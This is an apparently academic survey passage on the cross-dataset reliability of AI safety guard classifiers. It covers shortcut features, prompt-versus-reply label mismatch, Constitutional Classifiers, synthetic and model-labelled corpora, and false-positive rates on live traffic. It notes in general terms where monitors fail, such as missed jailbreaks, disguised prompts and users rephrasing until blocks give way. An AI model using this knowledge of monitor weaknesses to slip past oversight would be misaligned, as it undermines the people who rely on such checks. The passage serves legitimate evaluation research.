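A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) in effect repeated the ToxicChat experiment with newer training data and a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a separate guard on each of three sets of prompts to AI systems and tested each guard on all three sets. The scores are F1 for unsafe prompts.

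| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ToxicChat | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

On ToxicChat, classifiers trained on the two corpora from other sources score 13 and 14 points lower than the classifier trained on ToxicChat's own data. In 2023, the gap for the best older corpus was 20 points. Some of the improvement probably comes from the training data, since the newer corpora at least consist of prompts to AI systems.

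A larger model does not seem to explain it. Islam and colleagues also list scores for LEG, an earlier guard that comes in two sizes. When LEG was trained on Aegis 2.0, the larger size raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.68 to 0.70. When it was trained on ToxicChat itself, the larger size raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.79. The gap between training on ToxicChat and training on Aegis 2.0 therefore grew from 1 point to nearly 9. With WildGuardMix, the gap also grew, from 13 points to 17.

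Several other recent guards in the same comparison score between 0.71 and 0.81 on ToxicChat. These scores are hard to interpret because ToxicChat has been public since 2023 and some developers now train on it. If a guard was trained on half the dataset, its score no longer shows how well a classifier trained on other data transfers to AI conversations.

Meta's widely used Llama Guard models do far worse. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares fifteen guards in one run, reports F1 scores of 0.30 for Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and 0.26 for Llama Guard 4 (12 billion). Both scores are lower than that of the small RoBERTa classifier trained on ConvAbuse three years earlier, although the test prompts may not be exactly the same. Much of the poor performance is probably due to different definitions, because Llama Guard sorts texts by a list of hazards, while ToxicChat's labels also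 cover offensive language and sexism. A developer whose policy resembles Meta's could reasonably ignore the low scores.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a researcher shuffles all the examples, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. The classifier is tested on new examples, but they come from datasets it was trained on. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

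Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran both kinds of test on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 inputs to AI systems, of which 47% were malicious. Some inputs were users' prompts, and others contained emails or tool results that the system would read. The classifiers always judged the input, not the reply. They were activation probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal states instead of the text.

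With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on the left-out datasets, meaning it ranked a benign input above a malicious one in 0.4% and 8.8% of pairs, respectively. Across four language models, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on the left-out datasets than in cross-validation. A separate test set did not show this drop (AUC was 0.997) because its examples came from datasets used in training.

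Fomin's AUC calculation may have widened the gap. He pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets into one ranking, although a different probe had scored each dataset. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, its benign inputs can outrank the other's malicious ones even when both rank their own datasets well. The pooled figure is still relevant, because a developer who must set a threshold before seeing the target medium has much the same problem.

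Many of the datasets contain only one class. After Fomin merged two that were nearly identical in design, six were entirely malicious, five were entirely benign and six were mixed. In a single-class dataset, anything that reveals the source also reveals the label. For example, all the emails in the Enron dataset are benign. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% of a different sample when it did not. A company that relied on the first figure could greatly underestimate how many false alarms it would get.

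Single-class datasets account for only part of the gap in accuracy. On five datasets with a real mixture of classes, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower in the leave-one-out test than in cross-validation.

The leave-one-out test can also be too easy. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of similar harmful requests, so leaving out one still leaves similar requests in the training data. The probe caught 71% of these requests in the ordinary leave-one-out test, but 45% when Fomin left out both datasets.

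### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset each input came from. Its accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% with the model's raw internal states. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, each of which ideally stands for one concept.

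A probe could therefore recognise the datasets, but this does not show that it relied on doing so. To find out, Fomin measured how much the weight of each feature depends on any one dataset. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight that the probe gives to feature *j* after training on all the datasets, and let *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight after training without dataset *i*. The feature's **retention** is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ ( *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ ).

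A feature's retention is the share of its weight that remains when the probe is trained without the dataset whose removal shrinks that weight most. If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the datasets, 1.8 without the first and 0.06 without the second, its retention is at most 0.03.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights for each model, 14 were shortcuts with Llama-3.1-8B and 22 with Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and rose from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rose from 0.3 to 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious inputs as on benign ones, so a developer who checked only whether a feature separated the classes would have kept them.

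A feature with low retention may still be related to harm. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the attempts to extract a secret password. Without Mosscap, a feature that detects requests for a password would lose its weight, even though such requests are a sign of that attack. But all the Mosscap examples also begin with the same instructions to the system, and a feature that only recognised those instructions would lose its weight too, so retention cannot distinguish the two kinds of feature.

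Deleting all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. He then tested seven standard remedies, which changed average accuracy on the left-out datasets as follows.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
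| Weighting examples by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | 0.0 |
| Deleting 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

Domain-adversarial training probably helped little because base rates differ so much between datasets. With fully domain-invariant features, a classifier would have to flag the same share of Enron's benign emails as of Mosscap's attacks. The effects were also unstable, with a gain of 13 points on one dataset and a loss of 9 on another.

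Removing the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of emails and lowered it by 34 points on a dataset of tool results. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify the dataset therefore seem to contain some information about harm, so that removing them loses some of that information too. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, so better settings may exist.

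The same experiments show that a classifier's measured performance depends heavily on the test data. Llama Guard, which did badly on ToxicChat, caught 97% of the plain harmful requests here and flagged 3% of the benign inputs. But it caught only 29% of the jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules. A detector from the company Deepset, built to catch attempts to hijack a system's instructions, caught nearly everything but also flagged 82% of the benign inputs.

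### From prompts to replies

There are more labelled prompts than labelled replies, but labelling every reply to a harmful prompt as unsafe would introduce many errors. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and used a language model to judge whether each of the 41,944 replies complied with a malicious request. The prompts' existing labels matched the replies' labels only 50.46% of the time. Two people also labelled a sample of the replies, and the judge agreed with each of them more than 92% of the time, so the judge's errors do not explain the mismatch.

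About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful. In the mutual contamination model, the share *a* of replies labelled unsafe that are actually safe is about 0.93, and the share *b* of replies labelled safe that are actually unsafe is close to zero. Because *a* + *b* is below 1, a classifier can in principle still learn from these labels. But a perfect reply classifier tested on them would have an AUC of only about 0.53. The label errors also depend on the text, because a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt get the same label. A classifier that ignored the reply and judged only the prompt would therefore score much higher on this test than a perfect reply classifier.

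(Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Some of the source datasets use "malicious" for attempts to override a system's instructions, which need not ask for anything harmful.)

The share of harmful replies also varied by model, from 1.5% to 6.2%. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to write a harmful reply, only 18 led all seven to do so. One model's replies are therefore an imperfect proxy for another's, even when the prompts are identical.

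Mishra and colleagues then tested five existing classifiers on the replies, before and after fine-tuning them on this corpus. The table gives AUPRC on 6,998 test pairs. Random guessing would score about 0.036.

| Classifier | Before fine-tuning, with the reply | After fine-tuning, prompt only | After fine-tuning, with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (detects hijacked instructions) | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
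| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| LAYA | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

Before fine-tuning, none of the classifiers had a precision above about 50%. WildGuard, built to judge replies as well as prompts, transferred best. DeBERTa-v3, built to judge prompts, was hardly better than guessing. After fine-tuning, four of the five reached more than half of their final score without seeing the reply, which suggests they were still relying heavily on the prompt. The fifth, Llama Guard, was the most accurate when it saw the reply but failed completely without it.

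Fomin's objection applies to the scores after fine-tuning. The test prompts are new, but they come from the same four sources as the training prompts. The same language model also labelled both the training and test replies, so a classifier that learned that model's mistakes would score higher. The results show that native data help a great deal, but not how well the fine-tuned classifiers would do on replies from a model outside the original seven to prompts from a new source.

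### A guard that judged the prompt

Matched pairs can directly test whether a classifier uses the reply. Each pair has the same prompt with two replies, one safe and one unsafe. A classifier that uses only the prompt gives both replies the same label, so it never gets both right. Labeling each reply by coin toss gets both right in a quarter of pairs on average.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham, 2026), a report from the company that makes the guard, describes this test on an early version of the product. The guard classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than random guessing. It scores a reply word by word as the AI system writes it, and in 98% of the unsafe training replies the harm started with the first word. At that point the prompt is nearly all the evidence there is, so the guard learned to decide from the prompt. Prompt labels were not the cause,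 because the 478,532 replies it trained on had labels for the replies themselves.

Lenin and colleagues then trained the guard further on 106,043 replies chosen to correct this, half of them safe. About half of the unsafe replies began harmlessly but became harmful later. They averaged the weights of the old and new versions to make the final guard. Average F1 on six public benchmarks of AI replies rose from 0.728 to 0.836, and false positives fell by 38%. They had used these benchmarks to choose the rule that turns scores into verdicts, but a check on held-out halves gave almost the same F1, 0.833.

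A developer using Reddit comments would not encounter this shortcut, because comments have no prompt, but would also have no examples of long texts that start well and end badly.

### One guard on several sets of replies

Guards that read AI replies still perform very differently across datasets. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for several guards on public datasets of AI replies.

| Guard | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | WildGuardTest |
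|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Llama Guard 3 scored twice as high on XSTest as on SafeRLHF, though different base rates may account for part of that. Roblox Guard scored 25 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on SafeRLHF but 4 points lower on XSTest, and within each dataset the base rate is the same for both guards. A developer who tested both only on XSTest would choose Llama Guard 3, which does much worse on three of the other four datasets.

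Neither prompts nor replies are consistently harder to classify. On Aegis 2.0, which has labels for both, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 0.76 on prompts and 0.64 on replies. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a much smaller guard, with an F1 of 0.77 on prompts and 0.83 on replies.

### Reasoning traces at PAN 2026

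Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be unsafe even when the answer is safe. In 2026, PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, included a task on detecting unsafe reasoning. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), participants received a user's query, the reasoning and the final answer, and had to decide whether the reasoning was safe. The queries included harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless questions with alarming words.

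Condrey (2026) reports in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* that the test data differed greatly from the training data. The training texts were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and all in one language, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and came in more than 15 languages. Condrey's system came third of seven. The table shows macro-F1 for four of his early attempts.

| Method | Validation | Test |
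|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Linear classifier on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

Guessing scores about 0.5 on balanced classes, so none of these methods learned much that was useful on the test data. Harder test cases may explain some of the drop, but better scores were possible, since the winning team scored 0.75.

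In Condrey's figures, the two methods with the highest validation scores also had the two highest test scores, though in reverse order. This contradicts his conclusion that validation and test scores were inversely related and that the model with the best validation score did worst on the test. Validation scores poorly predicted how well a method would do on the test, but choosing by them would still have been better than choosing at random.

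Dividing the problem into two questions worked better. A large language model judged whether the query was harmful, and more than 100 patterns in 22 languages detected whether the reasoning contained a refusal. The system called the reasoning unsafe if the query was harmful and there was no refusal. This scored 0.640, and adding further verdicts from language models raised it to 0.660. None of these components had to learn from the long training texts. The rule's obvious weakness is that it ignores everything in the reasoning except refusals.

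Condrey attributes the failures to features that appear in the training texts but not in the test texts. In the competition's other task on reasoning texts, which was to tell human from AI writing, the phrase "Final Answer:" appeared in 93.6% of the training texts and in none of the test texts. A classifier that depends on such a feature can't use it on the test texts. This is the overlap condition applied to single features. But overlap did not guarantee success. Condrey added vocabulary measures that can be computed for any text, and they raised the validation score by 17 points but the test score by only 1.

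### The same harm in another format

AI systems that use tools produce records of their actions, called agent traces, as well as replies. Pham and colleagues tested whether guards trained on prompts and replies could also judge these records, and whether they could apply a policy supplied with the text. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.86 on ordinary sets of replies, but only 0.10 on ATBench, a set of agent traces. On two tests with supplied policies, it scored 0.04 (PolicyGuardBench) and 0.57 (DynaBench).

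To fix this, they took 1,000 cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite each one in other formats, so that the same harm could appear in a prompt, a reply, a longer conversation, and the traces of one or several AI agents. They then fine-tuned the guard on these cases. Extra training objectives rewarded similar internal representations for the same case in different formats and penalised confidence that the other formats did not support. The new guard, UniGuard, scored 0.66, 0.65 and 0.75 on the three tests, and its scores on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed.

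Most of the gain came from the training data. Averaged over the three tests, the original guard scored 0.24, a version fine-tuned on the same cases without the extra objectives scored 0.56, and the full version scored 0.69.

The extra objectives mattered more for the guard's confidence. Pham and colleagues measured this by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. An error of 40 points could mean that a guard is 95% confident and right 55% of the time. The original guard's error was below 10 points on ordinary prompts and replies but between 39 and 49 points on the three new tests. Correcting its scores on agent traces for a new base rate would therefore give a meaningless answer. UniGuard reduced the error on the new tests to between 6 and 10 points.

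UniGuard had trained on agent traces, but not on any laid out like those in ATBench, so "unseen format" here refers only to the layout. The two policy tests change the rules as well as the format, so they combine concept shift with covariate shift. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the guard can handle new kinds of harm.

### From a test set to live conversations

All of these tests use a far higher share of unsafe texts than most live traffic contains. Unsafe texts made up 47% of Fomin's data, 7.1% of ToxicChat and 3.6% of the replies in Mishra and colleagues' data. On those replies, the fine-tuned Llama Guard had 88% recall and 75% precision, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.1%. If one reply in a thousand were unsafe, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would be 7.5%.

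Even that calculation assumes the false positive rate carries over, and the Enron emails show how badly that assumption can fail. A static test contains only the harmless texts its authors thought to include. A live system may receive other kinds, such as contracts, song lyrics or medical records, and a single common type that the monitor wrongly flags can produce most of its alarms. A leave-one-dataset-out test at least shows how much the false positive rate varies between sources. Fomin cautions that the test's average could still be too optimistic or too pessimistic for real traffic, depending on how the chosen datasets relate to that traffic.

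Once a classifier starts blocking conversations, some users rephrase their requests until one gets through, so the classifier itself changes the texts that reach the system. A fixed dataset cannot reproduce this. ToxicChat and the corpus of Mishra and colleagues also contain only single exchanges, so they provide no evidence about harm that builds up over a long conversation.

Mishra and colleagues found that, given only the first 30% of a reply, their classifiers achieved about 85–95% of their full-reply AUPRC, which suggests that a monitor could stop a harmful reply early. But they scored the classifiers at fixed points and never ran the complete monitor. A monitor that checks every reply ten times has ten chances to raise a false alarm, and their results do not show how many safe replies it would interrupt.

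## Corpora written and labelled by language models

A language model can supply training data in two ways. It can write new examples, which are labelled according to the instruction, so a text is labelled harmful if the developer asked for a harmful one. It can also label existing texts, as GPT-4o did with the parliamentary speeches for ParlaCAP.

When a model writes the examples, a label is wrong if the model did not write what the developer asked for. A model asked for a harmful reply may refuse, and the refusal enters the corpus labelled "harmful". Models refuse some subjects more readily than others, so this noise is instance-dependent. Covariate shift is often the larger problem, because the generated texts may not resemble what users and AI systems write. The developer also chooses how many unsafe examples to request, so the corpus contains no information about the base rate.

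When a model labels existing texts, the texts stay natural, and if they come from the target medium, they have no distribution shift. But the labels contain the model's errors, which tend to recur on similar texts. For example, a model that mistakes one piece of black humour for a threat will probably do the same with the next. This noise is also instance-dependent, and a classifier can learn it.

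### Rare harms, cost and a written policy

A language model can write 1,000 examples of a failure that a developer would otherwise have to find among 2.8 million replies. It can also cover subjects that no user has raised yet. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard model for users' prompts, describes a corpus of 1.26 million prompts on 2,940 narrow subjects, some harmful and some harmless.

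Machine labels are cheap as well, at about 0.3 cents for each of ParlaCAP's speeches.

Both practices can also reduce concept shift, because the developer gives the model the policy instead of adopting the rules that someone else's raters followed. If the policy changes, the developer can generate or label the data again under the new version.

### From written rules to two classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used model-generated data to train classifiers that block information about chemical weapons and similar dangers.

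1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless topics in plain language. The harmful list for chemical weapons includes acquiring and producing certain agents. The harmless list includes school chemistry, household products and gardening advice.
2. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes prompts on these topics, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any refusals that slip through.
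3. Programs and language models vary the texts. They translate and paraphrase them, change the instructions to the system, and add known jailbreaks.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless prompts and replies, which they collect from contractors instead of taking them from users' conversations.
5. They fine-tune one language model to judge prompts and another to judge replies.

The reply classifier gives a new score after each token (a word or part of a word), and the system stops the reply if a score passes the threshold. During training, every partial reply gets the label of the complete reply. Training first uses the score at each token, then gradually switches to the highest score so far. This matches how the system works in use, where one high score ends the reply even if the rest would have been harmless.

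Anthropic's reply classifier never sees the prompt, so unlike the early version of HaloGuard 2.0, it cannot learn to judge the prompt instead of the reply. However, some replies make sense only alongside the prompt, for example when the user has taught the system a code. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

The method can still produce wrong labels. For an earlier version, a language model also generated new attacks and harmless prompts that resembled them. Sharma and colleagues left these prompts out of the chemical-weapons version because many of the "harmless" ones were so close to the forbidden topics that they made the labels noisier.

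### Refusals in real traffic

An early prototype, designed to catch attacks above all else, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version with the same rules had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on that traffic. Its developers had added many more harmless topics, reset the thresholds and varied the training texts more, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

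In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless topics, but kept the contractors' texts. These classifiers caught far fewer attacks. The loss appeared in recall because the test held the false positive rate fixed. A classifier that is poor at recognising harmless text needs a higher threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

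The reported false alarms for the chemical-weapons version come from several kinds of text. The figures for conversations count only what the classifiers blocked beyond Claude's own refusals.

| Texts | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 1.50% |
| 1,000 conversations about chemistry from WildChat | 3.4% |
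| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions | 26.05% |

The first figure represents about 19 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 0.55%. Most users would not notice a rate this low, but nearly every block would still be a mistake. If one conversation in 100,000 sought help with a chemical weapon, classifiers that caught every such conversation would still block about 380 harmless ones for each harmful one.

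This low rate also depended on real conversations, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds partly on WildChat. The WildChat figure in the table may therefore be somewhat optimistic.

The gap between the two sets of exam questions shows how much a false positive rate can vary within one subject. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult chemistry. In their comparison of classifiers that caught the same share of attacks, the larger ones generally flagged fewer of the chemistry questions.

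The training topics may also cause false positives. The harmless chemistry topics are mostly everyday and school-level subjects, with a few technical ones such as spectroscopy. If most of the advanced chemistry in the corpus is in the harmful examples, difficulty predicts the label, and the classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of harm. In preliminary experiments, adding harmless topics that an earlier version had wrongly blocked reduced false positives.

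The researchers measured recall on 5,681 prompts with disguises that were absent from the training data. The system refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Only the prompt classifier faced a new kind of text, because a prompt in an unfamiliar disguise can still lead to a familiar kind of harmful reply. The reply classifier did better on replies to the new disguises than on replies to the old ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the new disguises may have made Claude's replies worse and therefore more suspicious.

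### Harmful prompts with harmless twins

Terms such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern" occur in both plans for arson and the work of fire investigators. If only the harmful examples contain them, a classifier can do well in training by flagging those terms. To prevent this, *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs a harmful prompt on each subject with a harmless one that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, law or forensic work. Each pair, with all its translations and variations, goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, so remembering a topic from training does not help a classifier on the test.

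The twins address false alarms near the edge of the policy. Ordinary prompts can also cause false alarms, so the corpus includes general prompts on subjects such as cooking and programming. Of the prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are general.

The smaller of the two guards, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average false positive rate of 4.3% on seven public sets of prompts. The report gives the larger guard's average as 3.5% in the summary and 4.7% in the results. Measuring how much the twins contributed would require a comparison with the same guard trained without them, because the corpus differs from those of other guards in many ways. The developers based the style of their prompts on training data from the sources of four of the seven test sets, so the results are weak evidence of how the guards would perform on prompts from an unfamiliar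 source.

According to the report, in an early version the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, not their harmless twins. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both halves of each pair, but 45% of the English prompts in the final corpus are harmful, compared with 25% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so language still partly predicts the label.

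Translation also produced wrong labels. One model refused to translate a prompt into Swahili but wrote its refusal in Swahili. An English-language filter missed the refusal, which entered the corpus as a harmless prompt.

### Failures written to order

Generated texts often have a uniform style, which gives a classifier another shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* tries to avoid this by basing each new prompt on the length and tone of a real one. Evidence on how much style matters in AI replies comes from research on hallucinations, which are claims that contradict a reference text or have no basis in it. Hallucinations are not in themselves unsafe or off-topic, but classifiers trained to detect them face a similar problem.

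In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request with two datasets of mistakes that models made on their own. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged the replies without training examples, and the smaller Mistral 7B, which they fine-tuned separately on each dataset.

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | F1 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | F1 of fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
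|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | Natural mistakes | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural mistakes | 0.694 | 0.663 |

The hallucinations written on request were easier to detect than the natural mistakes, even for Claude, which had no chance to learn a particular dataset's style. But the fine-tuned model beat Claude by 17 points on the requested hallucinations and by only 5 points on one set of natural mistakes, and it did worse than Claude on the other set. The fine-tuned model probably learned to recognise how GPT-3.5 writes deliberate mistakes.

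HaluEval is also much larger, its reference texts are shorter, and half its answers are hallucinations, all of which could raise the score. Chen and colleagues did not test a HaluEval-trained classifier on natural mistakes. The comparison still shows that a nearly perfect score on failures written on request is no reason to expect one on real failures, but it does not measure how much performance is lost in transfer.

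### Relabelling public datasets

Publicly available safety datasets define harm in different ways, but a language model can relabel them all under one policy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 examples from nine datasets. GuardZoo contains prompts, conversations and records of AI agents' actions, so results on it are not specific to AI replies.

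Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) decided whether each example was safe and, if not, which of 15 categories of harm it belonged to. Mo and colleagues accepted the models' labels for the 20,133 examples where all three agreed on both questions, and people decided the labels for the remaining 12,327. Models therefore decided 62% of the labels in a collection that the paper calls "human-annotated".

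Mo and colleagues used the same definitions for every source, so they could test what happens when mainly the texts and the base rate change. They fine-tuned existing guard models on seven of the sources and left out the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, which consist of prompts.

| Guard after fine-tuning | Accuracy, training sources | Accuracy, left-out sources | F1, training sources | F1, left-out sources |
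|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2% | 84.8% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 88.6% | 83.9% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.0% | 81.5% | 0.91 | 0.37 |

Much of the fall in F1 comes from the lower share of unsafe examples in the left-out sources. Accuracy and F1 together imply that about 60% of the test examples from the training sources are unsafe, but only 15–24% of those from the left-out sources. A drop from 60% to 20% would by itself lower Llama Guard's F1 from 0.90 to about 0.7, close to the 0.66 it scored.

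By contrast, Qwen3Guard's figures imply that it caught at most about 35% of the unsafe prompts from the left-out sources. Three guards that were almost equally good on familiar sources therefore differed greatly on new ones, so a shared set of labels did not guarantee transfer.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose three models each label 90% of texts correctly and their errors are independent. All three will agree on 73% of the texts, and only about 0.1% of the labels they agree on will be wrong.

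Suppose instead that 5% of the texts mislead all three models in the same way, perhaps because they describe violence in fiction. Each model is still right 90% of the time, and the remaining errors are still independent. The models then agree on 86% of the texts, but 5.8% of the agreed labels are wrong. As with the copied keyword list, shared errors raise agreement and lower the accuracy of the resulting labels.

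Nobody knows how many errors GuardZoo's three models share. If 5.8% of the 20,133 labels they agreed on were wrong, that would be nearly 1,200 errors. Mo and colleagues chose models from different companies to offset any one company's biases, but the models may still have learned from similar texts and similar ideas of safety. Sending disputed cases to people does not catch shared errors, because the models agree on those cases.

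A developer can estimate the error rate by having people label a random sample of the agreed cases. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%.

*DT-Guard*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), uses repeated answers from one model to check existing labels. GLM-5.1 relabelled 1.9 million examples from public safety data, about half prompts and half replies. If its label matched the original, the researchers kept the example. If not, GLM-5.1 judged the example three more times. When all three answers supported the change, experts either confirmed the new label or removed the example. When the answers differed, the example was labelled "borderline". About 58% of the examples remained.

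Repeating the question reveals uncertainty, but not errors that the model makes every time. The expert check catches these only when the original label was right, because an example whose original label matches the model's enters the corpus unchecked. The original label could well have the same error, since language models also produced some of the labels in publicly available safety datasets.

Liu and colleagues report that their guard has an average F1 of 0.886 on ten sets of prompts and 0.870 on seven sets of replies. They also changed the training method, so these scores do not measure the benefit of relabelling alone.

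Even when a language model changes many labels, it can be unclear whether the original labels were wrong. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), who work for a company that sells guard models, had Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel 48,218 texts, a mixture of prompts and other material. It changed 20.9% of the labels, 9,738 from "violation" to "acceptable" and only 341 the other way. They attribute this to keyword-based labels in the original data, and they checked samples of the changes. But a model that was more lenient than the policy would produce the same pattern.

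### Blind spots that pass from model to model

*HaloGuard 1.0* used a language model to check whether translated prompts had kept their harmful meaning. The model failed in a trial with Amharic, where it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The developers turned off the check for Amharic and some other African languages. Keeping it would have removed nearly all the harmful examples in those languages and left the harmless ones.

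A classifier can also inherit ideas of harm from the model it is built on. Sharma and colleagues trained the same classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku before and after its safety training, and those built on the earlier version did better. They suggest that safety training had taught the model to treat every discussion of, for example, explosives as harmful, while the constitution covered only chemical weapons.

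### Random and text-dependent errors at the same rate

Chen and colleagues used TRIVIA+, their own dataset of AI replies, to test whether label errors that depend on the text do more damage than random ones, as the theory suggests. Several people had labelled each reply, and the majority label was treated as the clean one.

The researchers then made three versions of the training set, each with 15% of the labels wrong. In the first, they flipped labels at random. In the second, they used the labels of particular annotators wherever these differed from the majority, and in the third, they used dissenting labels from any annotator. A language model labelled a fourth version and got about 25% of the labels wrong. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on each version and tested it on clean labels.

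| Training labels | Share wrong | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Random flips | 15% | 0.631 | 73.2% |
| Particular annotators' dissenting labels | 15% | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting labels from any annotator | 15% | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Language model | 25% | 0.643 | 70.1% |

Every kind of noise lowered F1 by 2 to 3 points. Accuracy fell only with the text-dependent errors, but Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between random and text-dependent noise. (The introduction to their paper nevertheless claims that text-dependent noise, as opposed to random noise, hinders detection significantly.)

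This result is consistent with the theory, because annotators tend to disagree about borderline replies, and errors near the boundary are the benign kind of instance-dependent noise. The experiment did not include errors concentrated on plainly harmless texts, such as those of the labeller who flags a dialect. Although a quarter of the language model's labels were wrong, training on them gave an F1 only 2 points below that from clean labels.

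The machine labels were much worse for testing. Chen and colleagues took the model that had produced them, added three examples to its instructions, and tested it as a detector. Its F1 was 0.929 on its own earlier labels but 0.692 on the clean ones. A Mistral 7B trained on clean labels scored 0.708 on the machine labels and 0.663 on the clean ones. The labelling model therefore led by 22 points on its own labels but by only 3 on the clean ones. With randomly flipped test labels, both detectors scored lower than on clean ones, at 0.613 and 0.620.

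## Classifiers for off-topic prompts and replies

Whether a prompt or reply is off-topic depends on the system's task, which developers usually describe in the system prompt, the instructions that the system receives before a conversation starts. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, call a user's prompt off-topic if it is "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt".

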